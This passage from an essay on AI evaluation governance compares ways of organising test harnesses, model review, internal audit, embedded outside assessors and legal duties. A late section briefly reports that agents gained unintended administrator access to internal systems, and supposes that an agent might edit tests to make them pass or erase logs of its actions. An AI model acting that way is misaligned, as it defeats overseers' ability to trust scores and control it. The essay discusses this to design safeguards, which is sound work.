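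| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy (May 2025) | Responsible Scaling Officer, with advice from other experts | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework (February 2025) | Councils such as the AGI Safety Council | The councils approve a response plan once a model reaches an alert threshold |
| Microsoft, Frontier Governance Framework (February 2025) | Staff who assess the model and write a recommendation | The executives in charge of AI governance, or their delegates |

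There is no public evidence that any of these bodies owns an evaluation harness, and they read results that other people produce. The developers therefore already seem to separate decisions from tools at the top level. The choice between one office and two mainly concerns the level below, where people run the tests, interpret the scores and draft the advice.

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that OpenAI was replacing its Preparedness Framework. A month later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Reviewers would then need reliable scores throughout training as well as before a release, so a harness that broke for a week could delay a training run or let it continue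 on bad evidence.

### What a combined office would do better

People who maintain a harness know how its scores can be wrong. They have seen models fail because a tool was missing from the sandbox, or pass by finding an answer in an old log. A reviewer without that experience might have accepted Claude Opus 4.5's first score on CORE-Bench, which was far too low.

Few people are qualified to review models. Gomez and colleagues rate audits of a model's own behaviour as the most expensive kind, partly because they require AI safety specialists and secure access to the model. A developer with only four or five suitable people may be unable to staff separate offices for tools and reviews properly.

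An office that both maintained the tools and reviewed models could also learn of odd behaviour well before the formal review, because maintainers support tests throughout development. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests on a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

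A combined office could also get its tools adopted more easily by accepting scores only from the shared harness, because every team with a release date would then start using the harness. But a separate review unit could make the same rule, so this supports cooperation between two offices more than a merger.

### Who checks the instruments?

An office that reviews models with its own tests is also judging its own work. If it finds a fault in a grader, it has to admit that its earlier advice may have been wrong. Gomez and colleagues warn of this problem when people move from a safety team into internal audit, because they may end up auditing controls they helped design unless the company imposes a cooling-off period. They see a similar conflict when an outside audit firm also sells tools to the company it audits.

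A tools office also needs users. If managers judge it by how many teams adopt its harness, it could have a reason to avoid reviewing a large team harshly, because it might lose that team as a user. Even without lying, a reviewer could call a worrying result inconclusive and ask for another round of tests after the launch.

A small error at Anthropic suggests what a second reader can add. In May, METR (2026) published a review of the part of Anthropic's February risk report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 could automate research. Anthropic had surveyed staff about their use of the model and counted one missing answer as negative. The mistake was easy to check, but it was still there when the report reached METR. METR also criticised the survey's size and wording, and found that the report's evidence didn't adequately support its conclusion. It still agreed that the risk was very low, based on other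 evidence that included its own tests.

Internal audit would add a check on both offices. Gomez and colleagues describe three levels it could cover: whether tests of the model are valid, whether surrounding systems such as logging and access controls work, and whether the right people make decisions with the right information. They favour having an employee lead the audits and bring in outside specialists when needed. The most sensitive material can then stay with employees, while the outsiders make the findings more credible to people who would distrust a company's review of itself.

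The paper's proposals come from auditing practice in other industries, and it doesn't test them at an AI developer. Timing would be a problem because annual audits are the usual standard for high-risk areas, while major AI releases come about every 110 days by the paper's figures. A fault introduced the day after an audit could affect three releases before the next audit. Even a rapid review takes six to eight weeks, and eight weeks is about half the gap between releases. Auditors can check that somebody tests the harness regularly, but they can't do that testing themselves. Automated checks would be faster, but somebody has to oversee those too.

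### One faulty test in three layouts

Suppose a developer adds stronger safeguards to any model that solves at least 50 of the 100 tasks in a hacking test, and its new model solves 60. But a maintainer has just updated the grader, which now rejects any answer that ends with a blank space. 24 of the 60 correct answers end that way, so the model scores 36 and seems not to need the safeguards.

An error that lowers the score is especially hard to catch because nobody has a reason to complain. If the grader had wrongly raised the score from 36 to 60, the team that wanted to release the model would have investigated at once.

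| Layout | Who would probably notice | How everyone could miss it | Who repairs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| One combined office | The maintainers, if they recheck old results | The people who approved the update also trust the score | The same office |
| A tools office beside a separate reviewer | The reviewer, by reading failed attempts | The reviewer sees only the final score | The tools office, at the reviewer's request |
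| An outside steward | Another organisation that installed the update | The fault is in the developer's private code | The steward, or the developer for private code |

In a combined office, fixing the problem could take an hour once somebody noticed it. The person who approved the update might well read a few transcripts afterwards, but would probably look for signs that the model had failed, because they had already decided that the grader worked.

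A separate reviewer has no such stake in the update. The log contains 64 failed attempts, 24 of them wrongly marked. If the reviewer reads five at random, the chance of seeing at least one wrong verdict is 91 per cent. The reviewer needs access to the full log and enough skill to recognise a correct answer, so the review unit still needs technical staff. Separation also makes the grader slower to fix, because the reviewer has to convince the tools office that the grader is broken.

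With an outside steward, such as Meridian Labs, several organisations run the same code. If five others installed the update and each had a 30 per cent chance of noticing the fault within a month, the chance that at least one did would be 83 per cent. That's useful, but a month may be too long, and the steward couldn't see which of the developer's confidential results were wrong. The steward also wouldn't decide whether to release the model, so the developer would still need a review unit.

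For confidential tests, a tools office with a separate reviewer seems the best of the three arrangements. An outside steward could still maintain the public core of the harness. In any of the arrangements, the easiest protection is to rescore a set of saved answers after each change to a grader. In this example, rescoring would have revealed 24 changed verdicts before anyone used the new version.

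### What outside assessors can check

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that six people from METR would have employee-like access to the company. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Anthropic wants evaluators who understand how tests can go wrong and own no shares in the company they evaluate. METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, but developers give it free access to models, according to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*.

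METR published two documents from this work in November. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. An internal unit might have found it hard to disagree so publicly. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Readers therefore have to trust METR's reading of that evidence.

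Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff and too many social ties to Anthropic, and because Anthropic can revoke any authority it grants. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. The point about revocation is hard to rebut, since any company in the pilot for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which involved Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, could have withdrawn without the public finding out.

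OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from 16 November, names four outside organisations:

- Apollo Research has six people inside OpenAI for four months to study whether models try to subvert human control, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).
- METR will look for bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that the company's tests and monitors may have missed.
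- Transluce, a non-profit research lab, will review the company's own tests for behaviour such as deception.
- Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will mainly help OpenAI's researchers to monitor and debug training.

Transluce would be the most likely to notice a faulty grader. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that for six weeks from early December, Transluce staff can read selected tests, many transcripts from earlier runs and the models' raw reasoning. OpenAI approves the staff, decides on requests for more access and can ask for redactions. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, so the public wouldn't learn from its report about a fault that affected only those models.

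The full report will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company. Assessors can also take disputes to the committee. *OpenAI Report Card*, written by critics of the company, says all but two of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on the company's board, which gives some reason to doubt the independence of that last appeal.

In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Apollo explains that it can't publish information from conversations with OpenAI staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo can, however, disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something. A maintainer who wants outsiders to report a broken test would therefore do better to point them to a log than to describe the problem in conversation.

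Many safety researchers consider the programme far weaker than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mowshowitz agrees, though he welcomes the choice of assessors. Even with full access, these organisations would find faults and then leave. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI's principles for assessors allow time to fix what they find before publication. The company can use that time well only if an employee is already responsible for repairing the tests.

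### Does the law require resources for review?

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice comes closest to addressing this question. The code is voluntary, but developers can follow it to show that they comply with the AI Act, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft have signed it. Commitment 8 requires signatories to make someone responsible for assessing whether their risk management is adequate and reporting the results to the board or a similar body. Gomez and colleagues point out that the code lets companies choose how to organise this.

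Under the same commitment, management is to oversee the allocation of appropriate staff, money, information and computing power to the people responsible for these risks. An appendix calls for engineering support for evaluation teams, including help finding software bugs that make a model look less capable than it is. This comes close to requiring a maintained harness, and the faulty grader described above is almost exactly that kind of bug.

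The code does not specify how much support is "appropriate". *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) makes the same criticism of another part of the code, which promises outside evaluators appropriate access without defining it. A developer could argue that one part-time engineer was appropriate support for its tests, and a regulator would have no required minimum to cite in response.

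California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and describe the internal governance that implements it. The law sets no minimum budget or staff, and it doesn't require a review unit separate from the tools team. It does require an anonymous internal reporting channel for employees who work on serious safety risks, which might help a maintainer whose managers were ignoring a broken test.

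SB 53 could affect tools less directly. A developer must follow its own published framework and can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation if it doesn't. A promise in the framework to rescore saved answers after every change to a grader would therefore have some legal force, which unfortunately also gives the company's lawyers a reason to leave it out.

### Who may change a test

Anyone who can edit a shared grader can change the score of every model it evaluates. An AI agent might do this without any hidden purpose. If someone tells it to make the tests pass, changing the tests may be the quickest way.

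Agents have already gained access that no one meant to give them. The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) says the agents involved in the Hugging Face incident also obtained administrator access to some of OpenAI's internal systems. An agent with that access to the machines that hold a harness could rewrite a test or delete the record of its own actions. In August, OpenAI tightened sandboxing, network access and permissions across its research systems and paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it strengthened its safeguards, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

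OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20 per cent in computing overhead, according to Constantin, so a researcher short of computing power also has a reason to want it switched off. Someone who would gain from switching off a monitor shouldn't be able to do it alone.

A developer could control changes to its important tests like this:

1. Anyone, including an agent, can propose a change in a separate copy of the code.
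2. The harness rescores saved answers with the new version and lists every verdict that differs.
3. A person from outside the team whose model is under test approves or rejects the change, much as OS2 tries to separate coding from checking. An agent can comment, but its approval doesn't count.
4. The review unit automatically receives the approved change and the list of affected scores.
5. The model under test runs with credentials that can't reach the harness's code, its logs or the approval system.

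These steps would slow down repairs. In an emergency, the maintainers could make a change first and get the outside approval within a day, as long as nobody used the new scores for a release decision before then. They could also skip most of the steps for experimental tests that don't inform release decisions.

Somebody still has to administer the permissions, and that person could bypass them. An internal auditor could check whether anyone would notice by attempting a harmless unauthorised change every few months. The reviewers should be able to read every change but not make any, so that they never judge a model with a test they have just repaired.
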